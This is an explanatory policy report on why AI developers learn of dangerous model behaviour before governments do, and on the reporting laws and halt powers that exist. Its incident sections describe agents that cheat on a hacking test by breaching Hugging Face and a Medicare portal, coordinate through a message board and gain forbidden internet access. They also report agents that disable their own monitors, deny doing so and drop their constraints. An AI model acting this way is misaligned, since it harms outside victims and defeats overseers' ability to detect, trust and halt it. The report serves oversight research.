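# Information asymmetry between AI developers and governments in emergency halt decisions

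## Why does the developer know first, and why does that matter for a halt?

Information asymmetry is an economics term for a decision in which one party knows more than another. Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) know more than the governments that oversee them about what a system can do and what it has already done. This matters most when somebody must decide whether to stop a system immediately. The company usually sees the signs of danger first because it controls the computers that run the system. The legal power to order a stop, where it exists, belongs to a government that may hear of the danger days or months later.

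### The systems and their developers

*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) uses the British government's definition of a frontier model as a highly capable general-purpose AI model that can do a wide variety of tasks and matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Which models meet that definition changes as AI advances, so lawmakers usually prefer a threshold based on the amount of computing used in training. An executive order by President Biden, since rescinded, set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Companies that train frontier models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, are called frontier developers.

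An AI agent is a model that can use tools to run programs, open web pages and send messages. It may work toward a goal for hours without a person approving each step. Agents are much of the reason a halt can be urgent. Unlike a chatbot, which stops once it has answered, an agent that is breaking into a computer system continues until it succeeds, fails or somebody stops it.

Developers also use these models internally, for their own work or tests, often before anyone outside the company has seen them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines a slightly narrower term, internal deployment, as making a system available only within the organization that developed it, where it already performs real tasks. The most common example is writing software, and the paper cites a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI was generating about 90 percent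 of the company's internal code.

A halt stops an AI system wholly or in part. A developer can stop a training run, the model's use inside the company, or its use by customers without stopping the others. It can cut off access to a hosted model, which customers use over the internet while it stays on the developer's servers, but it cannot recall an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone may download and run. Maldonado (2026), in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, concludes that a switch-off power works fully only for hosted models and that the useful time to intervene with open-weight models is before publication.

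### Where the evidence is

The developer of a hosted model has logs of what users asked, what the model answered and which commands an agent issued. Monitoring software scans those logs and raises alerts, and test results show what a model did when researchers tried to get it to do something dangerous. An outsider who sees only the finished work can miss important problems. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes a case from the evaluation group METR in which a model asked to update a web application instead made a screenshot of a fake version, which on its own would have looked like success.

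When a model is on public sale, outsiders get some evidence about it from users' complaints, researchers' tests, journalists' reporting and competitors' search for weaknesses. Kwon and Casper point out that internal use produces none of this evidence, so outsiders learn only what the company discloses. They contrast this with nuclear power, where US Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors work on site with live access to monitoring data, and with medicines, where companies must submit trial protocols and results before and during testing.

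The systems that outsiders cannot see may also be riskier. Developers sometimes run "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request because they lack the usual training to refuse. An internal system may have permission to read confidential code, change experimental code and launch training runs, none of which a customer's chatbot can do. It may also change from week to week because no customer needs a stable version. A safety assessment can therefore go out of date with no release to mark the change.

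Internal models also tend to be ahead of public ones. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes companies using systems internally, sometimes long before release, and argues that they may have commercial reasons never to release their best future systems. Arnold and Llerena expect the gap to grow as AI speeds up its developers' research. A government that studies only public models would then be preparing for the dangers of outdated models.

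The developer may not be the first to know. Its monitoring may miss the behaviour, and a victim may notice it instead. In July 2026, the AI platform Hugging Face announced a break-in five days before OpenAI announced that its own agents were responsible. But the victim sees the damage to its own systems, while the developer still has the records that show which model broke in, under what instructions and with which safeguards off.

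### Three gaps in knowledge

The most obvious gap is that the government does not know anything has happened. Public records do little to help. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) noted that the AI Incident Database, with more than 2,000 reports, covered only tangible harms from deployed systems and left out near misses. Investigative powers do not help either if officials have no reason to use them. Kwon and Casper describe the problem as circular, because oversight needs information that only oversight could compel. Their example is the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, under which regulators could ask for code, data and model weights but would first have to know which company to investigate.

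In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organizations somewhat overstated the problem when they told Senate leaders that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into what unreleased models can do. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, already requires periodic summaries of the risks of internal use. But the summaries don't include the underlying test data, and Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in the law for anyone independent to check them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) adds that developers have no standard procedure for reporting on the models they use internally, which makes their accounts hard to compare.

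A government may also know that something happened but not know what it means. Suppose an agency learns that an agent has escaped a sandbox, a sealed computing environment meant to keep it off the internet. The escape could mean that the sandbox was badly built or that the agent has a startling new ability. To tell which, officials would want to know how hard the escape was, what instructions and incentives the agent had, how its safeguards differed from those of public models, and how much effort it took to regain control. Arnold and Llerena list questions like these and observe that existing reporting laws, which require little more than a date and a brief summary, are unlikely to answer them.

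Better reports would help only if the recipient could use them. Kolt and colleagues say a government recipient needs four qualities: the security to protect sensitive material, the technical competence to interpret it, the resources and legal authority to respond, and the independence to do so impartially. An agency can be secure and technically competent but lack the resources and authority to respond. Arnold and Llerena worry about such a case, in which a report could stay in a state office with little authority and never reach the federal bodies that could act on it. They note that some state laws restrict the sharing of what companies disclose about internal use.

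Sometimes the government knows something that the developer does not. An intelligence service may have learned that a foreign state is exploiting a model, or a rival company may have reported a weakness that several models share. Reporting rules can widen this gap. Under the scheme that Kolt and colleagues propose, details of how each company develops its models go only to government, so officials could see a pattern across companies that no single company could see. When the US Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, the government presented its evidence only verbally, according to Maldonado. Requiring the developer to report more would not help in these cases, because the government has the missing information and may be unwilling to release it.

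### Five moments and the time between them

Five moments mark the course of an emergency. The dangerous behaviour begins, the developer detects it, the government is told, the government decides, and the system stops. If *t*<sub>1</sub> to *t*<sub>5</sub> are the times of these moments, the total delay is

*t*<sub>5</sub> − *t*<sub>1</sub> = (*t*<sub>2</sub> − *t*<sub>1</sub>) + (*t*<sub>3</sub> − *t*<sub>2</sub>) + (*t*<sub>4</sub> − *t*<sub>3</sub>) + (*t*<sub>5</sub> − *t*<sub>4</sub>),

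or, in words, detection plus notice plus decision plus shutdown.

An invented case shows how the delays add up. A developer uses an unreleased agent to maintain its own software. The agent starts copying employees' passwords to a server outside the company, and an engineer notices four days later. The company investigates, talks to its lawyers and tells the government after another ten days. Officials take two days to decide on a halt, and the company needs six hours to carry it out. The table compares this case with three variations.

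| Case | Detection | Notice | Decision | Shutdown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original course | 4 days | 10 days | 2 days | 6 hours | 16 days 6 hours |
| Very fast government order | 4 days | 10 days | 1 hour | 1 hour | 14 days 2 hours |
| Notice within one day | 4 days | 1 day | 2 days | 6 hours | 7 days 6 hours |
| Developer halts on detection | 4 days | not needed first | not needed first | 6 hours | 4 days 6 hours |

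If the government took one hour to decide and another to enforce its decision, the sixteen-day delay would shrink by about two days. If the company reported sooner, the delay would shrink by nine days, even with officials as slow as before. These numbers are arbitrary, and if the company reported promptly but the government hesitated, faster government action would matter more than earlier reporting. But a fast shutdown order does little good when the company reports late, because the government can't act until it knows about the problem.

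All four rows include the same four days before detection, which only better monitoring could shorten. Harm also doesn't build up evenly over the delay. If the agent copied every password in its first hour, even the halt in the last row would come too late to protect the passwords, though perhaps not too late to stop a thief from using them.

The intervals also affect one another. A report that arrives within a day will probably contain less information than one that arrives after ten days, so officials may need longer to decide. Detection also takes time. Software raises an alert, an employee reads it, and someone senior later concludes that it is serious. Legislators have to choose one of these points as the trigger, the fact or belief that starts the duty to report. The reporting clock, the time allowed for the report, starts at the trigger. Under Ortega's proposal, the clock starts when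 the company discovers an incident and runs for at most 24 hours, after which a government agency would coordinate emergency containment where appropriate. The proposal covers only publicly deployed systems, so it would not apply to the password-copying agent.

The intervals are often unknown for real incidents. After the Hugging Face break-in, Arnold and Llerena were still asking how long OpenAI had taken to detect the breach, how long it had taken to contain it, and how quickly it had warned those affected.

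### Who can order a halt today

The United States has no federal statute designed for ordering an AI system to stop. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no federal law aimed specifically at frontier developers. The Commerce Department nevertheless forced a shutdown with its June order against Anthropic. It did not publish the order, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), summarizing the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, calls the order the first enforcement of export controls against a live AI model. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* identifies other old laws that officials might stretch to cover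 AI, including the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Defense Production Act. Lawfare reported that the Defense Production Act's most recent extension ran only through September 2026. The European Union has a power written for AI models. Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, the European Commission, the Union's executive, may "where necessary and appropriate" request that a provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission may also request measures to reduce a risk, but only after an evaluation under *Article 92* has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at Union level. It is uncertain how far "withdraw" and "recall", which are terms for products on a market, apply to a model that has never left its developer.

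American lawmakers have proposed to supply the missing power. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on July 23, 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to slow or stop them, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order either step, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). These provisions address the decision and the shutdown, the last two intervals in the table. Two later proposals pair emergency powers with incident reporting. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced the SAFE AI Act on November 19 as an outline without legislative text. On November 18, Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards*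 (2026) reported recommendations to the state of California that would let the state order an immediate shutdown.

Three remedies could shorten the time between detection and a halt. The first is an emergency notification duty, which requires the developer to tell a public authority within a fixed period. The second is to place embedded assessors (independent evaluators with continuing access) or government liaisons (officials who report to a public authority) inside the developer, so that outsiders don't have to rely on the company's own report. The third is a halt-first rule, which allows or requires the developer to stop the system on its own judgement and explain itself to the government afterwards.

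## What did the incidents of 2026 show about who knew first?

Two of the 2026 incidents have a fairly full public record. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in one and an Australian government health portal in the other. OpenAI had evidence of each break-in on its own computers from the start, but its staff took nine days to recognise what had happened in one case and as many as 54 in the other. OpenAI then waited four weeks to tell the Australian government, and the news took nine days to get from the agency that received it to the prime minister's office.

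### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets that other people build on. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into it while taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers, and they were trying to cheat. Both GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale, and a more capable research model took part. OpenAI (2026) explained that it ran the test without the filters that block dangerous requests from customers to measure the most its models could do.

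The first signs came two months earlier. In a technical report published on August 26, OpenAI described an agent that tried and failed to reach the internet during a training run on May 8. On May 12, another agent left a note on a shared internal server asking for a missing file. More agents found such notes and began using the server as a message board. By May 26, some of them had internet access that OpenAI had meant to deny them. An internal team noticed both the message board and the internet access at about that time.

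On June 26, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the shared server, and a security tool raised an alert the next day. The staff on call traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using the server as a message board, but advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On July 4, the server failed under the agents' traffic. Responders then found an unauthorised administrator account, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI told the maker of the server's software about the flaw on July 6 and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7, and by July 8 agents were back on the internet.

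According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), two groups of employees saw the message board before the July 5 response, one in late May and one on June 27. The leaders of the response did not know about the board or see why it mattered that the agents were communicating, so they repaired a server, which they thought was the problem. The developer had an internal information gap like the one between developers and governments.

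Between July 11 and July 13, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face then announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the attack. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

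On July 19, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm about agents attacking the company's own research systems, but nobody yet connected it with Hugging Face. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside OpenAI, and they contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its agents' role on July 21, ten days after the break-in began.

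The discovery was partly luck. OpenAI's report treats the attack on the company's own systems as separate from the chain of events that led to Hugging Face. If the agents had not attacked those systems, the July 19 alert would not have gone off, and the discovery might have depended on Hugging Face following up on the server name.

OpenAI's monitoring software, which checked models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, had missed the break-in partly because the company had concentrated it on employees' coding tools rather than on research runs. OpenAI later tested a review system that it offers to customers on a set of runs from the incident. The system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. The experiment was preliminary and used runs that OpenAI already knew to be bad, but it suggests that existing tools could have caught much of this behaviour.

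OpenAI carried out the halt in stages, starting on July 20, when it stopped the active ExploitGym runs and blocked the test. By July 23, it had shut down work involving the research model's family, and on July 25 it stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. On July 29, it shut down one more saved version that it had since found. OpenAI took nine days to find and stop everything, even though it was working on its own computers and had every reason to hurry, compared with six hours for the developer in the invented case above. It has since begun building tools that would let staff quickly stop all tests of a given kind.

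OpenAI also now expects on-call teams to pause the work when its monitors raise a severe alarm, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On June 27, the staff on call had established that the activity was real but let the run continue.

It is unclear when OpenAI first told a government. Its account of the initial response mentions outside lawyers, the security firm CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and the software maker, but no public authority. Hugging Face had complained to law enforcement by July 16, and officials could read OpenAI's public announcement on July 21.

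That announcement was incomplete. OpenAI described the stronger model on July 21 as a "pre-release" model, then said on July 28 that it was an internal prototype never intended for release. It also disclosed that the agents had used four accounts on other companies' services. When Hugging Face published a 23-page report in late July, OpenAI added a seven-point update to its own statement, according to Fortune (2026). Arnold and Llerena had asked in July whether OpenAI had seen similar incidents before. The August 26 report confirmed that it had, five weeks after the first announcement. An official who knew only what OpenAI announced on July 21 would not have known about the warnings in May and June.

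### The Medicare portal

The Australian breach happened three weeks before the Hugging Face breach but came to light two months after it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the most detailed chronology, drawing on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released through parliament on November 23.

Early on June 19, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the safeguards that public models usually have. After trying and failing to get non-public data from a government health institute, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that the incident may have compromised three other government systems.

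Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, learned of the breach from OpenAI. OpenAI found it only because the Hugging Face incident had prompted a search through billions of past training and test runs. Its security team had documented the breach by August 12. On July 28, OpenAI had written that its review had so far found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face intrusion. That may still be true, since the agent at Hugging Face did far more. But on that date the Medicare breach was already 39 days old, and by OpenAI's account, the company did not discover it for another two weeks.

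OpenAI then took 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that collects press reports and company statements, OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and then give the agencies a detailed account, but now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had published preliminary findings one day after making the connection. It may have moved faster there because that break-in was already public, while the Australian one was still unknown outside OpenAI.

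The notice arrived at 2:42 a.m. on Thursday, September 10, at an email address where members of the public report security flaws. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had seen patient records, personal information or passwords, and it offered a briefing. Staff checked the inbox once a day and began work on the message on Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived. After the weekend, they tested the reported weakness, confirmed it on Tuesday, September 15, and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber intelligence agency, the same day.

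The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the breach until nine days after the email. Bot Mutiny cites press reports that Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on September 22, twelve days after OpenAI had offered them. Government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government did. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public while attending the United Nations General Assembly, and Australian media were reporting it by September 24.

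The question of when the government was told therefore has several possible answers. The email arrived on September 10, somebody read it on September 11, the cyber intelligence agency heard on September 15, and the prime minister's office heard on September 19. If a law measured only the time until the developer sent its notice, the nine days from September 10 to September 19 would not count as delay.

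By September, there was probably nothing left to halt, because OpenAI had found no sign that the model had kept its access. But the delay left the weakness in the portal open to anyone else who found it. For the four weeks after OpenAI documented the breach, Services Australia had no reason to fix that weakness.

OpenAI apologized on September 28 in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers on October 6, and the company conceded that it had botched its handling of the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, lists the use of a general email address among the failings.

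### Other cases that the companies disclosed

Anthropic announced in July that its models had hacked into three organizations during testing (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior*). Merken and Scarcella specify that these were cybersecurity tests. It is unclear when the intrusions happened, who noticed them first and whether Anthropic told a government before it told the public. The intrusions do show that more than one developer's models have broken out of a test and into other people's systems.

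On September 16, OpenAI published six more cases, the first under a new framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing misbehaviour by its models. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company also introduced an internal process for raising such problems, after the confusion of May to July had shown that one was needed. All six cases came from training or testing. In one, an unreleased model wrote notes telling itself to disregard its normal constraints. In another, an agent uploaded files to the internet without asking the user. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes a further case in which a model removed an "obligation to be subservient".

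A month later, OpenAI disclosed four more cases, involving financial, medical and government data, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI rated two of the four as "critical", yet it did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

The message board, the forbidden internet access and the Medicare breach all date from May and June, and it is unclear why. OpenAI was training several new research models in those months, so its agents may actually have behaved worse. But OpenAI also searched its old records after July, having tuned its monitors to catch the kinds of behaviour seen at Hugging Face. Such a search finds more cases like the one that prompted it and may miss other kinds of misconduct.

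On October 20, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had weakened the systems that monitored them. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported that the agents did this while carrying out tasks and that one later denied it. OpenAI did not class the cases among its most severe, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026). CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) places them in a series of safety scares at leading developers. It is unclear when the behaviour occurred or when it was detected.

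Despite the modest rating, these two cases matter for who knows first. An agent that weakens its developer's monitors reduces the developer's head start over governments, and the developer may then learn of the next problem from a victim. Both cases arose in internal coding work, where OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring before July. Extending the same monitors to research runs fixes the gap that the Hugging Face breach exposed, but it does not protect the monitors from the agents. The denial also shows, though this matters less, that investigators cannot rely on an agent's own account of what it did.

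### The delays compared

The table lists the dates and, in brackets, the number of days since the behaviour began. Australian dates are in local time. Some accounts of the Medicare breach give 84 days instead of 83 because it was still June 18 in the United States when the breach happened.

| Case | Behaviour began | First to notice | Developer understood | Government told | Public told | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
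| Hugging Face breach | July 11 | Hugging Face, by July 16 (5) | July 20 (9) | By Hugging Face, by July 16 (5); by OpenAI, unclear | July 16 (5); OpenAI's role, July 21 (10) | Test, July 20 (9); research model, July 25 (14) |
| Medicare portal breach | June 19 | OpenAI, by August 12 (54) | By August 12 (54) | September 10 (83) | By September 24 (97) | None reported |
| OpenAI's ten cases published in September and October | Unclear | Unclear for most | Unclear for most; months later for two "critical" cases | Unclear | Six on September 16; four by October 16 | Unclear |
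| Two cases of weakened monitoring | Unclear | Unclear | By October 20 | Unclear | October 20 | Unclear |
| Anthropic's three intrusions | Unclear | Unclear | By July | Unclear | July | Unclear |

The Hugging Face row starts with the break-in. Some OpenAI employees had seen agents on the message board and the internet about six weeks earlier, so the company could also count as the first to notice. However, it did not understand these events, which led to the breach. Hugging Face knew it was under attack but not who was responsible. In the Medicare case, the developer knew first, and the victim depended on it completely for information. Outsiders can also be the first to know. Merken and Scarcella mention further incidents that outside researchers had identified and linked to OpenAI's agents, although these were still allegations in September.

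No government in the table was the first to notice an incident, even when the victim was a government. This supports the usual assumption that officials learn last, but it is weaker support for the assumption that developers learn early. Detection took about two thirds of the 83 days before OpenAI's email reached Australia, and most of the ten days between the start of the Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's announcement.

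Nearly all the evidence comes from OpenAI's voluntary disclosures. OpenAI has published more cases than Anthropic, which could mean that its models misbehave more, that it searches harder or that it is more willing to publish. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Chan that OpenAI's disclosure process was a step in the right direction but remained internal and voluntary. Nobody outside the companies can say how many cases they have found but not disclosed.

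The measured delays are also likely to be too short, because the breaches that take longest to find are the most likely to be missing from the table. For example, a June breach that OpenAI doesn't discover until next spring is not in the table yet, and a breach that its monitors never catch will not be added.

None of these incidents was a catastrophe, so they are a poor guide to how fast anyone would notice one. Hugging Face found an intruder running code on dozens of its servers, while an agent that read some statistics and left went unnoticed for weeks. More destructive behaviour would probably attract attention sooner, but it might do its damage within hours. An agent preparing something serious might, for a time, look much like the one in Australia.

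The dates allow a rough test of what a faster report would have achieved. If OpenAI had been required to tell a government within 24 hours of understanding what had happened, Australia would have heard by August 13, four weeks earlier than it did. For Hugging Face, the deadline would have been July 21, the day OpenAI went public anyway. If the 24 hours had started with the security alert of June 27, a government would have heard by June 28, thirteen days before the break-in, but OpenAI would have had to report an event that its own staff did not think worth stopping.

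## What must developers report today, to whom and how fast?

Several governments already require frontier developers to report serious incidents. American and European rules set deadlines ranging from 24 hours to 15 days, whereas OpenAI took 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. But the American laws cover so few kinds of incident that their deadlines may seldom apply, and a report may go to an authority that cannot act on it.

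These reporting duties are new. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only China and the European Union had adopted such mandates for general-purpose AI by July 2025. California followed on September 29, 2025, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027, and until then California's is the only one of the three state laws in force.

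| Law | Trigger | Clock | Recipient | Required contents | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Date, why the incident qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Determination or reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Same as California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 1, 2027 |
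| Illinois, SB 315 | Reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred | 72 hours | State emergency management agency and Attorney General | Date, why the incident qualifies, short description | Same as New York | January 1, 2027 |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Awareness of a model's involvement in a serious incident | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | European AI Office | Timeline, harm, people affected, the model's part, root cause, corrective action | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
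| China, generative AI measures | Unlawful content or misuse by a user | No fixed number of hours or days | "Relevant authorities" | Not specified | Suspension of the service | 2023 |

All three state laws also require developers to report a critical safety incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Developers send this report to whichever authority is appropriate for the incident, such as the police.

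### The three state laws

The full text of SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Somebody gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, which causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside any test meant to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

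A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

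The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) define the term the same way. Some summaries describe an earlier version of the New York law. For example, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives New York's threshold as 100 people. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on March 27 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), uses 50.

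The 24-hour deadline applies only once something qualifies as a critical safety incident, and three of the four kinds require that harm has already happened. Suppose a model escaped its developer's control and seemed likely to kill somebody within days, but had not yet hurt anyone. An emergency halt would be most useful then, but the developer would have no duty to report the escape under these laws unless the model had also deceived the developer in the way the fourth kind describes.

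The three laws also start their main reporting periods at different points. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, but the law does not define "discovering". New York's 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough facts to support a reasonable belief that one has. Illinois uses only the reasonable-belief test.

That test makes it harder for a company to postpone its report until it has finished investigating, as OpenAI said it did in the Medicare case. The reporting period might even begin when employees have the facts but do not understand them, as happened at OpenAI in June. The test depends on which belief the facts would support, and the text does not clearly require anyone to have formed that belief. No court has yet considered this reading, because neither law is in force.

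A report can be very short. California requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. The developer does not have to say whether the model is still running, which copies it has shut down or who else may be in danger, though an official considering a halt would want to know these things first. The developer may amend its report when it learns more but does not have to. New York's office can write rules that require more information after an incident, but the California and Illinois laws grant no similar power.

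These laws cover models that have never left the developer, since they apply to any incident involving a developer's frontier models. However, New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, so it might not cover a research model that a company trains and runs elsewhere.

Every frontier developer must report, but only large ones, with annual revenue above $500 million, can be fined under the law for failing to do so. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company just above the threshold and far less for the largest developers. Only the state's attorney general can sue to collect it.

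None of the three laws lets the office that receives a report stop the model. In California, the Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports and may pass them on. It may also review reports from the public, so a victim such as Hugging Face could file one itself.

Large developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. In California, a developer can choose another reasonable schedule, while in New York and Illinois the agency must agree to it. A state can learn of a danger from these summaries before any harm occurs, but quarterly reporting is too slow for an emergency. Arnold and Llerena also warn that without minimum standards for risk assessments, a duty to share them rewards companies for assessing less. The state laws partly address this by requiring large developers to publish a safety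 framework that covers internal use, and by fining those that do not follow it.

Illinois will go further in 2028, when large developers must hire an independent auditor each year. The audit will cover compliance with the section of the act on frameworks, public reports and internal-use summaries, but the duty to report incidents is in a different section. An auditor would look at the company's procedures for identifying and responding to incidents, but would have no clear duty to check whether the company had reported them. Levi and colleagues describe the audit more broadly, as covering compliance with the act's obligations.

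Incident reporting in Illinois should begin with the rest of the act on January 1, 2027, because the statute gives no separate date for it. The statute applies the later date of January 1, 2028 only to the framework and the audit, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists reporting among several duties in a sentence that opens with that date.

### Europe and China

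The European Union sets its deadlines by the kind of harm. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for developers' staff, list four of them:

| Time to report | What has happened |
|---|---|
| 2 days | Critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted |
| 5 days | Cybersecurity is seriously breached, which includes the theft of model weights |
| 10 days | Somebody has died |
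| 15 days | People's health or fundamental rights, the environment or property have suffered serious harm |

These deadlines come from the Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show how they will meet their obligations under the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the safety chapter. Meta has not, so it must show that it complies in some other way.

The European rules cover much smaller harms than the American ones. A single death counts whether or not anyone has lost control of the model, and a serious cybersecurity breach counts even if nobody is hurt. The European rules also require more information. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report must explain the root cause and the chain of events, and describe what the company has done or recommends.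 The Code's text in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* also states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

The AI Office, which receives the reports, is part of the European Commission, so the Commission can learn of an incident and then use its own powers to have the model restricted or withdrawn. No American state office can do this under its reporting law. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) dates the start of the Commission's enforcement powers to August 2, 2026, a year after the duties began.

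The European rules may not cover models that a developer keeps for internal use. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The Code expects its signatories to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release, but it is doubtful whether this general commitment creates a duty to report an incident involving a model that the act's definition excludes. The American laws cover internal models but require reports of very few incidents, far fewer than the European rules do.

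Article 73 of the AI Act sets a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, such as software that employers use to choose between job applicants. It applies to particular uses of AI rather than to frontier models as such. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* gives the deadlines as 15 days in general, ten when the incident may have caused a death, and two for widespread infringements or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A company that does not yet have all the facts can send an incomplete report first.

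China's rules on AI services are mostly about content. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes two sets of rules from 2023. Under Article 14 of the Interim Measures for generative AI services, a provider must promptly remove unlawful content, adjust its model where necessary, and report both the incident and any misuse by users. The rules on "deep synthesis", which includes deepfakes, require providers to remove illegal or harmful material, keep records and report to the Cyberspace Administration of China and other departments in a "timely" way. The institute notes that Article 14 is not directly tied to catastrophic risk. The Interim Measures apply to services for the public in China, so they do not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

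China sets much shorter deadlines for reporting cybersecurity incidents. Under Cyberspace Administration measures in force since November 2025, operators of critical information infrastructure must report a relatively serious incident within one hour, and most other network operators within four. These duties fall mainly on the operator of the network where the incident happens. If a Chinese developer's agent broke into another company's network, officials might well hear of it within hours from the victim rather than the developer, and the victim might not know whose agent it was.

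### The Hugging Face breach under the state definition

In July 2026, Arnold and Llerena examined whether the Hugging Face breach met the definition of a critical safety incident that California, New York and Illinois share. They concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the breach, even though its agents had broken out of a test and attacked another company. Only California's law was in force at the time, but the conclusion would be the same under the other two states' laws.

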